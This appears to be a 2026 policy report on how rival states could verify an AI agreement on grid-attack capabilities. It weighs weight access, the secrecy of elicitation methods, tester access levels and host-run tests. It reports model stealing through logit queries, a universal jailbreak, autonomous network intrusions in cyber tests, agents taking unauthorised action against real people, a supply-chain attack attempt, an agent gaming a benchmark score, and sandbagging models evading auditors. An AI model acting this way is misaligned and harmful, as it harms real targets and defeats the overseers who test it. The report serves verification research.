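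### Could the problem feed on itself?

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these difficulties reinforce one another. The inspected state restricts access because it fears spying. This leaves doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement in the other country use to demand more access. That demand makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Daley writes about monitoring the computers used for training, but the argument also applies to weights.

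In the grid case, suppose B allows only queries and its model passes. A can't rule out that the model would fail after fine-tuning, so critics in A's legislature call the result worthless and insist on white-box access. B takes this as proof that A wanted the model from the start, and stops releasing full records of the model's attempts. Better AI could make this worse, because B has to consider what A's future systems might learn from records A keeps today.

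The distillation dispute shows how the first step could happen. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to look for unusual prompts and new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. A capability test can look much like distillation, with thousands of systematic queries from a new account. If B's developers followed the same advice to prevent copying, A couldn't trust a low score unless it knew they had switched this defence off.

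But Daley's own historical example ended in a stalemate rather than a spiral. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. They couldn't agree, so that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. In the missile negotiations of the 1980s, by contrast, the United States reduced its demands and Soviet leaders decided that their military had exaggerated the danger. The loop keeps growing only if each restriction leads to a larger demand. It can stop if A accepts some doubt or finds other evidence.

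Daley hopes to slow the loop through "filterability", meaning that a check should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it might reveal, and let the inspected state see exactly what information leaves. A single score nearly passes this test, while a copy of the weights fails it completely. Daley regards it as conjecture whether monitoring of frontier computing could meet the standard against a hostile state.

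### What a controlled interface would save

If A fine-tuned the model through an interface on B's machines, A would never receive the weights, so B would avoid the worst loss. The "high" ratings in the RUSI matrix may overstate the risks of this arrangement, because a single row covers both fine-tuning on a tester's own data and unrestricted changes to the weights. Hurel and colleagues classify the first as grey-box access and the second as white-box access.

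Even a limited interface can leak design details. At each step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to produce a score for every possible next token. If there are 8,000 internal numbers and 100,000 possible tokens, the scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Anyone who collects slightly more than 8,000 full sets of scores can detect this limit and learn the length of the internal list, a design choice that developers often keep secret. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who stole part of a commercial language model.

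B can prevent this leak by returning only text. The grid test would lose little, since A mainly needs to know whether the attack worked. A could still use the answers for distillation, though B could limit their number or keep the full records on its own machines.

The more serious danger may come from A's software. To train its model by reinforcement learning on A's exercises, B would have to run them, including their hacking tools, on computers connected to the model. Hurel and colleagues warn that backdoors in connected tools could give attackers lasting access, and they rate this risk "high". They also list ways to steal a model by observing the hardware that runs it. B could isolate the test or use secure enclaves, but an interface protects the weights only as well as B's own security does.

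Outsiders can't easily judge how well any developer could protect its weights from a determined state, partly because companies disclose few security incidents. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that documents dozens of ways to attack model weights. They also describe a former Google employee charged with stealing information about the computing systems Google uses to train its AI. If A had already stolen B's weights, a test would do B little further harm, but B could hardly plan on that assumption.

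An interface would therefore prevent most of B's loss, as long as B can keep A's software away from the weights. B could refuse to run that software and accept only worked examples, but A would then learn less from a low score, because it couldn't use reinforcement learning.

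## Why are elicitation methods themselves worth keeping secret?

An interface would protect B's weights but leave A's exercises, tools and scoring rules on B's machines, where B could copy them. A has good reason to object, because a method that raises a model's test score usually also makes the model better at the work the test represents. If A has found a way to stop a model losing track during a long intrusion, B can use it to keep the same model on track during a long software project.

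Not every elicitation method is worth keeping secret. Training away refusals raises scores, but B already knows how to do that. Some other methods raise scores only by exploiting how a test is marked, so B would gain little from them.

### From a prompt to a product

One valuable elicitation method began as a five-word prompt. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" before each of a model's answers. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, another set of maths problems. The weights didn't change, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have badly underestimated the model.

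Two years later, OpenAI built the idea into a product. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI now advises developers not to tell such models to think step by step, because they already do. Wharton Generative AI Labs found that the value of the instruction varies considerably with the model and the task.

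Testers can still add to what the product does by default. When OpenAI had o1 attempt each AIME problem 1,000 times and ranked the answers with a trained scoring function, o1's score rose to 93%.

OpenAI also decided not to show users o1's raw reasoning, and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train their models on that reasoning. If A sent B worked examples for fine-tuning, the examples might well contain the same sort of reasoning in full.

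### What a method is worth in computing power

Researchers have tried to put a value on such methods by asking how much extra computing power would have done the same job. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train a model, and C′ is what developers would have needed to reach the same score without the method. One of their examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing power used in Toolformer's original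 training.

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute it would take to match the gain from each elicitation method they surveyed. For most methods the answer was more than 5 times as much, and for some more than 20 times. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning, which needs no extra training, matched an increase of more than 9 times on many benchmarks. They based these estimates on other people's papers and have little confidence in any single one. The gains also tend to be confined to particular tasks, whereas extra training compute helps more generally. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites a range of 5 to 20 times as a reason to take elicitation seriously.

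Those estimates predate reasoning models. Almost a year after o1 appeared, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that the gain from early reasoning models was roughly 10 times, with a plausible range of 1 to 100. Part of that gain comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while maths and programming gained most.

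Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that improvements in AI software as a whole cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. It attributes much of this to better data, though there is too little public information to measure the trend in post-training (the work done on a model after its initial training). OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score each attempt. A's intrusion exercises are such an environment, so A would be giving B something companies pay heavily for.

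A also couldn't send a training method that reveals existing abilities but can't build new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, depending on how the training changes the range of behaviour the model can reach. Once B has the method, B can apply it to other tasks.

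### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues analyse this problem as part of the wider question of where rival states could safely cooperate on technical AI safety. They identify four risks of cooperation. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of an electricity grid. It could also let the rival commit sabotage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

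Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research to be one of the easier areas for cooperation. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used probably doesn't improve the model. Two governments can often limit such checks to claims they both already know about. Developing verification methods could still reveal details of chips or of a data centre's security, and a rival might hide a backdoor in the verification tool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws.

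General protocols are also fairly safe, in their view, because the protocols mostly record what everyone involved already knows. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to shape international standards to suit their own interests.

Evaluation methods are harder to share because they could help the rival in particular. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the prompt "think step by step", which is valuable to testers but also directly improves the model. Someone trying to build a dangerous ability can also use a good test to measure their progress. Testing for cyberattack skills may require sensitive information, and joint exercises may require privileged access to the models.

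They don't conclude that rivals should avoid the subject. Tests for false or biased content, for example, needn't involve sensitive information. But A and B can't limit themselves to such tests, because their agreement concerns attacks on a grid.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. They also made Soviet weapons safer without making them more destructive. It is much harder to share elicitation methods that would make a rival's AI safer without also making it more capable.

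### What a test protocol gives away

A strong protocol for the grid test would contain at least six kinds of material, and A wouldn't lose the same thing by revealing each. These are rough judgements, and much depends on how specific the material is:

| Part of the protocol | Helps B improve its models? | Reveals national-security knowledge? | Gives B a target to optimise against? |
|---|---|---|---|
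| Training tasks | Yes, especially if a computer can score them | If they copy real networks or attacks | Yes |
| Reward design (what earns the model points in training) | Yes, and it may carry over to other skills | Seldom | Yes |
| Expert data, such as worked intrusions | Yes, if B has nothing as good | Often | Partly, by showing what good work looks like |
| Tools and scaffolds | Yes, including for ordinary products | If they include secret attack tools | Little |
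| Scoring rubrics | Yes, if B turns them into rewards | If they show which steps A's experts consider decisive | Yes, very directly |
| Threat knowledge | A little, mainly for attacks | Yes | Yes, by showing which dangers A tests for |

A rubric for marking answers can also be used to train a model. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built an automated judge that uses rubrics to grade attempts at replicating scientific papers, then used its grades as the reward for training an AI scientist called Faraday. B could similarly use A's marking scheme for intrusions to train its model to carry them out. It could also reward low grades, so that its model failed A's exercises but could still attack a real grid.

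Threat knowledge is the part a government would least like to hand over. One reason AISI gives for states to run their own tests is that state-backed evaluators can bring national-security information into them. Suppose A knows of an unpatched flaw in a common brand of grid controller and builds an exercise around it. If B saw the exercise, it could fix the flaw in its own grid and exploit it in A's. A would probably leave the exercise out, and so would not find out whether B's model could exploit the flaw.

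OpenAI faced a milder form of this dilemma when it wrote up its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wanted other developers to be able to use the approach, but they recognised that attackers could also learn from the paper. They therefore described the training only in outline and did not release the fine-tuned weights. They judged that the remaining danger did not outweigh the benefit of openness.

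The outline by Wallace and colleagues is still informative. They name the public biology datasets, explain how they made faulty laboratory protocols for the model to correct, and report which methods didn't help with hacking. Leaving out the other details would delay an amateur much longer than a state. They observe that assembling some of the datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, but a government can hire experts.

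### How much does a description reveal?

An October 2026 experiment by AISI and SecureBio gives some idea of how far a skilled reader can get from a short description. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four AI coding agents to rebuild three biological AI tools: ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures; and an unnamed molecule-design tool whose code is secret.

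Each agent received training data and either the abstract of the paper describing the tool or the whole paper. It then had 12 hours on a single graphics chip, without internet access. The researchers tested the rebuilt tool on one function and expressed its score as a percentage of the original's. They ran three attempts for every combination of agent, tool and description, 72 in all. The ranges below run from the weakest agent's average to the strongest's:

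| Tool | From the abstract | From the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret molecular design tool | 100.5–101.6% | 99.2–100.7% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 67.9–101.0% | 76.7–109.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol | 0–19.6% | 0–22.8% | $31.24 |

The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5, matched ProteinMPNN from the abstract alone. The developers' published code reached only 89% under the same limits. Reading the whole paper raised the average across agents from 84.5% to 92.2%. The agents were optimising for one measure, so scores above 100% don't mean that they built better tools overall.

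No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but only by returning stored copies of known protein structures, a method that raises the score and nothing else. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached only about 60%, with almost none of the folded sheets common in natural proteins. The original training code scored zero in 12 hours, so the time limit may have been part of the problem.

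Two features of the experiment make the successes less alarming for A. First, the agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it, but in only 3 of 24 for the secret tool. Second, the test for the secret tool was easy, because it mainly checked whether the molecules were chemically valid.

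Every agent received the training data, so the results can't show how well someone could do with only a description. They suggest, however, that withholding code and detail does little to protect a method once a rival has suitable data, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more work on controlling data. If A sent B its training data and let B do the fine-tuning, B would have at least as much to work with as these agents had.

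Reconstructing an elicitation method also differs from rebuilding a tool, because the hard part may be finding out which of many settings works. Falck and colleagues point out that replicating a paper usually reveals details the paper left out, so it takes some of the same exploration as new research. B has the staff and computers for that. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) is another sign that agents can do part of the work.

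### The case for sharing, and its price

A might have less to protect than it thinks, because much of the craft of elicitation is already public. METR (2024) published guidelines advising testers to use the best-performing version of a model and to distinguish easily fixed failures from real limits on ability. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and released Inspect, its software for running tests. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could share such software without the risks of sharing the methods they run on it.

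Rivals also catch up. DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, according to Epoch AI. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a secret method gives A only a half-year lead, A loses at most that lead by revealing it. These catch-up times are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a developer can close the gap by distillation without rediscovering the rival's methods.

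The most practical argument for cooperation is that A and B could agree to use only methods both already know. Bucknall and colleagues expect such protocols to give a rival very little. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A and B could each keep their private techniques secret and still use them at home.

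Leaving out a method that only A knows makes the test weaker. This matters little at first, because B can't cheat with a method it hasn't discovered. But B might discover it six months later and use it on a model that has already passed. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper comparing elicitation techniques, notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. A pass based only on methods both states know therefore has to expire, or B has to accept repeat tests.

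Leaving out methods known only to B is more serious, because B could use them as soon as the inspectors left. B won't volunteer them, and A can't ask for methods it doesn't know exist. A's best substitute is its own private methods, which may achieve much the same thing in a different way, but a test limited to shared knowledge excludes those too.

A could again ask for a stricter threshold, like the "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues propose for protective measures, but it would have to guess how much the excluded methods would raise the score. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on A and B's intrusion exercises. If the methods could be equivalent to anything from 1 to 100 times the training compute, as Epoch AI estimated for reasoning, excluding them could lower the score by 0 to 20 points, and A would have to lower the limit from 60% to 40%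 to be safe.

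## What access do governments get from their own developers?

How much A would have to guess depends on what B lets it do to the model. The best guide to that is the access developers already give testers they have little reason to fear. There seems to be no public case of a leading AI company giving its own government a copy of an unreleased model's weights, or letting it fine-tune an unreleased model.

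A rival state could hardly expect more access than developers give their own government, though the comparison isn't exact. Companies limit testing partly because it takes staff time and delays releases, and a government that wanted an agreement could order its developers to accept both. It would be much less likely to order them to give their weights to the other side.

### Three levels of access

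Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that outside testers need: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, the model's raw reasoning, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the testers' data, the probability of each token, the filters' responses | All the internals, fine-tuning with the testers' own loss function |
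| Information | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, a brief account of the company's own tests | Detailed test methods and settings | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the design of the scaffold |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |

A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise, so whoever writes it decides what the model learns to do. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the testers' own data as grey-box access, as RUSI's risk matrix does. They reserve white-box access for testers who can also choose the loss function and see everything inside the model. A would need AL2 to train B's model on worked examples of intrusions. Reinforcement learning on A's exercises, the method OpenAI relied on for gpt-oss, probably falls between AL2 and AL3, because A would have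 to decide how to score attempts.

More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 3% of the time. A tester who sees the token probabilities can read that figure directly, while a tester who sees only answers would need hundreds of tries to estimate it. But testers who get three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold or rerun what failed, so even detailed documentation of the training data would do them little good.

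Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much risk. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information and acknowledge that companies may give testers more or less access than it suggests.

### What American and British testers receive

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

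CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on leading models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Classified testing largely solves the problem of secret methods, at least between a government and its own developers. Officials can presumably test a model with exercises based on secret knowledge of real attacks without showing the exercises to the company. This works because the company trusts the government with its model, whereas B would not trust A with its model.

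Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on the same day CAISI did. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together that November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

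OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. According to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it supplied both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and launch candidates of o3 to testers including the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Testers can therefore start early and then check whether later training has changed their results.

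Government testers got more access when they were looking for weaknesses in a company's safeguards. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI assistant that can act on websites, they received helpful-only models and could read the reasoning of the monitor that checks for misuse. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown the two institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and known flaws. A company gains directly from this testing because it can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. B would gain much less from A's finding that B's own model was too dangerous to deploy.

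Time has been much scarcer. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. These four cases can be placed roughly on the scale:

| Case | What the developer provided | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | AL1 for the model |
| Safeguard tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Helpful-only models and the monitor's reasoning | AL1 for the model, with more detail on safeguards |
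| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week before release | Below AL1 for time |
| CAISI's evaluations | Often versions with reduced or removed safeguards | AL1 for the model |

Testers also need to know that the version they tested is the one the company releases. In April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets round safeguards on any topic) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A would worry less about safeguards than about a late change to the model's abilities, because it would then have tested the wrong model.

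### Have developers shared fine-tuning or weights?

The closest public precedents for fine-tuning access come from outside government. Charnock and colleagues base AL2 partly on the fact that OpenAI allowed fine-tuning on custom data. In the gpt-oss study, METR recommended changes to the training, and OpenAI made them itself.

AISI tests fine-tuning on open-weight models, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the gap. In October 2026 it reported on protein models whose developers had kept hazardous material out of the training data. This filtering worked well as a safeguard, but fine-tuning could sometimes undo it. Governments can run such tests on any open-weight model, including a rival's, without asking permission.

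The classified tests might be an exception to the rule on weights. A secure government network usually has no connection to a company's servers, so a test there could require installing the model on the government's machines. NIST did not say in its announcement whose computers CAISI uses or who controls the files. Even if a copy is on a government machine, the developer may have encrypted it or sent its own staff to run it. A and B would have good reason to ask their own testers how this works, since it may be the closest either government has come to a transfer of weights.

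### What testers found with the safeguards off

The strongest recent result came from a test that, as far as its published conditions show, needed only a model with its safeguards off. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network with a planted way in. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted way in.

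On 1 December the AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy cyber test without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429, and one of its 12 runs ended early because of an unrelated fault.

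The models formed and tested theories about the network and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its simulated networks before. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its scale, and AISI said the results support that rating.

Some conditions made the task easier. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't show how the models perform with their cyber safeguards on, as in public use. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, like that of an attacker who already had a foothold, though the models had no passwords. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can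 GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

If B's model did this on a replica of a grid operator's network, A wouldn't need to fine-tune it. With 12 successes in 12 independent runs, A could be 95% confident that the model's success rate under those conditions was at least 78%. B could hardly claim that the model was harmless, though it might still dispute the setup error.

A and B would find a result like GPT-5.6 Sol's harder to use. A model that fails all 12 runs could still have a success rate as high as 22% with the same methods, at the same level of confidence. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and it found in separate work that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears. An agreement that lets a model through when it fails the task would need much deeper access than Zero Energy did.

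It would also need more time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's safety report on 17 November. Testers can run many copies at once, but they have to see how one round fails before improving the next. If each round took 42.6 hours, as GPT-6 Astra's median run did, four days would allow only two rounds. Money was a much smaller obstacle, since 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost about $2,000.

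Such tests can also go wrong. AISI disclosed in 2026 that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In a later post, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on. AISI has since tightened the security of its testing systems. Between friendly parties, such an accident leads to an apology and an incident report, but if A's testers were running B's model at the time, the victims might reasonably wonder whether A had done it on purpose.

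### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers began to give outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, who could watch models develop during training and talk to staff. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this work over five years. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

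On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact sensitive information.

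Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment discloses this because METR had kept the right to say when redactions affected its findings. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

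An earlier METR exercise had gone more smoothly. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in a few places marked in the report. That exercise examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, while the later one examined how the company makes progress, which is much closer to the knowledge that A and B would want to protect.

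On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

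None of these evaluators works for a government. The arrangements still show that a company can reveal a great deal to outsiders without giving them a copy of the model, because an employee can query the model, read its test records and question the people who trained it while the weights stay on the company's servers. But both companies chose evaluators they trusted, and B would not choose A's intelligence services.

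### Voluntary access and Europe's standard

Most agreements between developers and government testers are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how long a typical test lasts, which requests the company refused, or whether the company can block publication of a finding. CAISI's 40 evaluations include unreleased models that the public may never hear about. Some officials may have had deeper access than anyone has reported, and others may have had less than a phrase like "pre-deployment evaluation" suggests.

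Developers can also change their minds. In April 2026 Transformer complained that companies had no obligation to act on what government testers found. Access was uneven even within the United States, where the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview but CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access to it. Intelligence agencies and central banks in other countries worried that they were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations and AISI. A rival state is unlikely to get access easily if even allies are left out.

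The European Union has gone further towards a fixed standard. Companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code describes three standards a company might meet: best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. Meeting one of the first two standards may not be enough to comply.

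The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, roughly four times as long as the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Companies must give outsiders who monitor a model after release access to its versions with the fewest safeguards and to the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release. The Code allows companies to grant deeper access, such as fine-tuning with a custom loss function, to reduce the risk of under-elicitation, but it doesn't generally require this.

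A and B could adopt the 20 days fairly easily, because extra time lets A collect more answers but doesn't expose the weights. They would, however, have to define "appropriate". When a company cuts a test short, AISI can report that it ran out of time and try again with the next model. If B cut a test short, A would have to decide whether B had broken the agreement. They would therefore need to agree in advance on how many days A gets, which version it tests, and what happens if B refuses.

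## Can the host state run the tests while its rival watches?

B would have less reason to refuse a test if its own engineers ran it and A's experts only watched. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was similar, with METR as the outside adviser. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists foreign observers as an improvement on a developer's self-reported results, which provide very little confidence.

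For the grid agreement, a host-run test might go like this:

| Step | What B's engineers do | What A's observers see | What leaves the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing exercises | Load the pool that both states agreed | The draw of that day's exercises | The list of exercises drawn |
| Preparing the model | Make a helpful-only version | Whether it still refuses | A fingerprint of the model file |
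| Fine-tuning | Choose the settings and train the model | The methods, the computing power and the score after each round | Totals for each |
| Running the exercises | Let the model attack the replica networks | The attempts on screen, including failures | The numbers of attempts and successes |
| Stopping | Decide that more work would add little | B's reasons | The final score and any objection from A |

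The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It lets A check later that B is talking about the same model, but it does not by itself prove that B deploys that model.

Having the host run the tests protects the weights well. A's observers never touch the file, and they leave with only a few pages of numbers, which nobody could use to train a copy.

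A can also keep its best methods secret and still make some use of them. If a private training method adds 12 points to the scores of A's own models, A can take that into account when it interprets B's result. The observers would have to be careful with their questions, however, because an expert who asks why B never tried a particular kind of training reveals it to B.

### When does a weak test pay?

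B's engineers decide how hard to try, and B gains from a low score. Suppose the limit is 60% and B's model would solve 66% of the exercises if the engineers made a full effort. If they stop at 55% and say they have run out of ideas, the model passes.

A simple model shows when this is worth B's while. Let G be B's gain from passing falsely, L the penalty if A catches it, and p the probability that A does. An honest test would fail the model and gain B nothing, so B compares zero with

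(1 − p)G − pL

This is positive, and under-elicitation pays, when

p < G / (G + L)

If B gains G = 1 from a weak test that goes undetected and loses L = 3 if it is caught, it breaks even at a 25% chance of being caught. At a 10% chance, B can expect to gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from a weak test. At a 40% chance, it can expect to lose 0.6. G also rises with the value of the model, so B has the strongest motive to hold back on the models that A most needs it to test properly.

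A could compensate for a low p with a higher penalty. At p = 10%, L would have to be more than nine times G. But A's main penalties are ending the agreement and restarting the race, which would hurt A too, so B might doubt that A would impose them. Heavy penalties also make mistakes more harmful. If A wrongly accused 10% of honest hosts and L were 9, an honest host with a weak model would lose 0.9 per test on average, nearly the whole value of a false pass.

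p is probably low. A weak effort and a weak model produce the same low score, and A can't see effort directly, only signs of it such as hours worked and computing power used. Engineers who choose poor training settings on purpose look much like engineers who choose them by mistake. Even an honest team fails to elicit some of the model's capability, so if A later gets a higher score from the same model, B can reply that methods have improved since the test.

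Testers struggle to detect deliberate underperformance even when they have direct access to the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which another team had trained to underperform on certain tests. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that weren't trained to underperform. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but A's observers would have much less evidence to work with than these testers did.

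### Making a weak test harder to hide

A's first remedy is to require a minimum effort from B, such as 10,000 chip-hours of fine-tuning, ten attempts at each exercise and the use of every method on an agreed list. Observers can easily check how much work B does but not how well B does it, since B could spend all 10,000 hours on training that it expected to fail.

The list of methods is more useful, and it could include a technique from the auditing game, which is to train the model on a single correct demonstration of the task. This brought out the full performance of every model that was holding back. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was unreliable for catching cheats. That hardly matters for A, because the agreement limits what the model can do, whatever the reason for its first low score. The result comes from fairly simple models of sandbagging, though, on questions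 with clear right answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that proving elicitation was good enough may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

A's observers could also pick the exercises at random on the day, so that B can't prepare the model for them or choose the ones it is worst at. The score would be less precise with fewer exercises, since chance typically moves a score near 60% by about 5 points with 100 exercises, compared with 1.5 points with 1,000. The observers could also pick some finished runs at random and have B repeat them, to confirm that the recorded scores are real. But random selection doesn't help if B makes an equally weak effort on every exercise.

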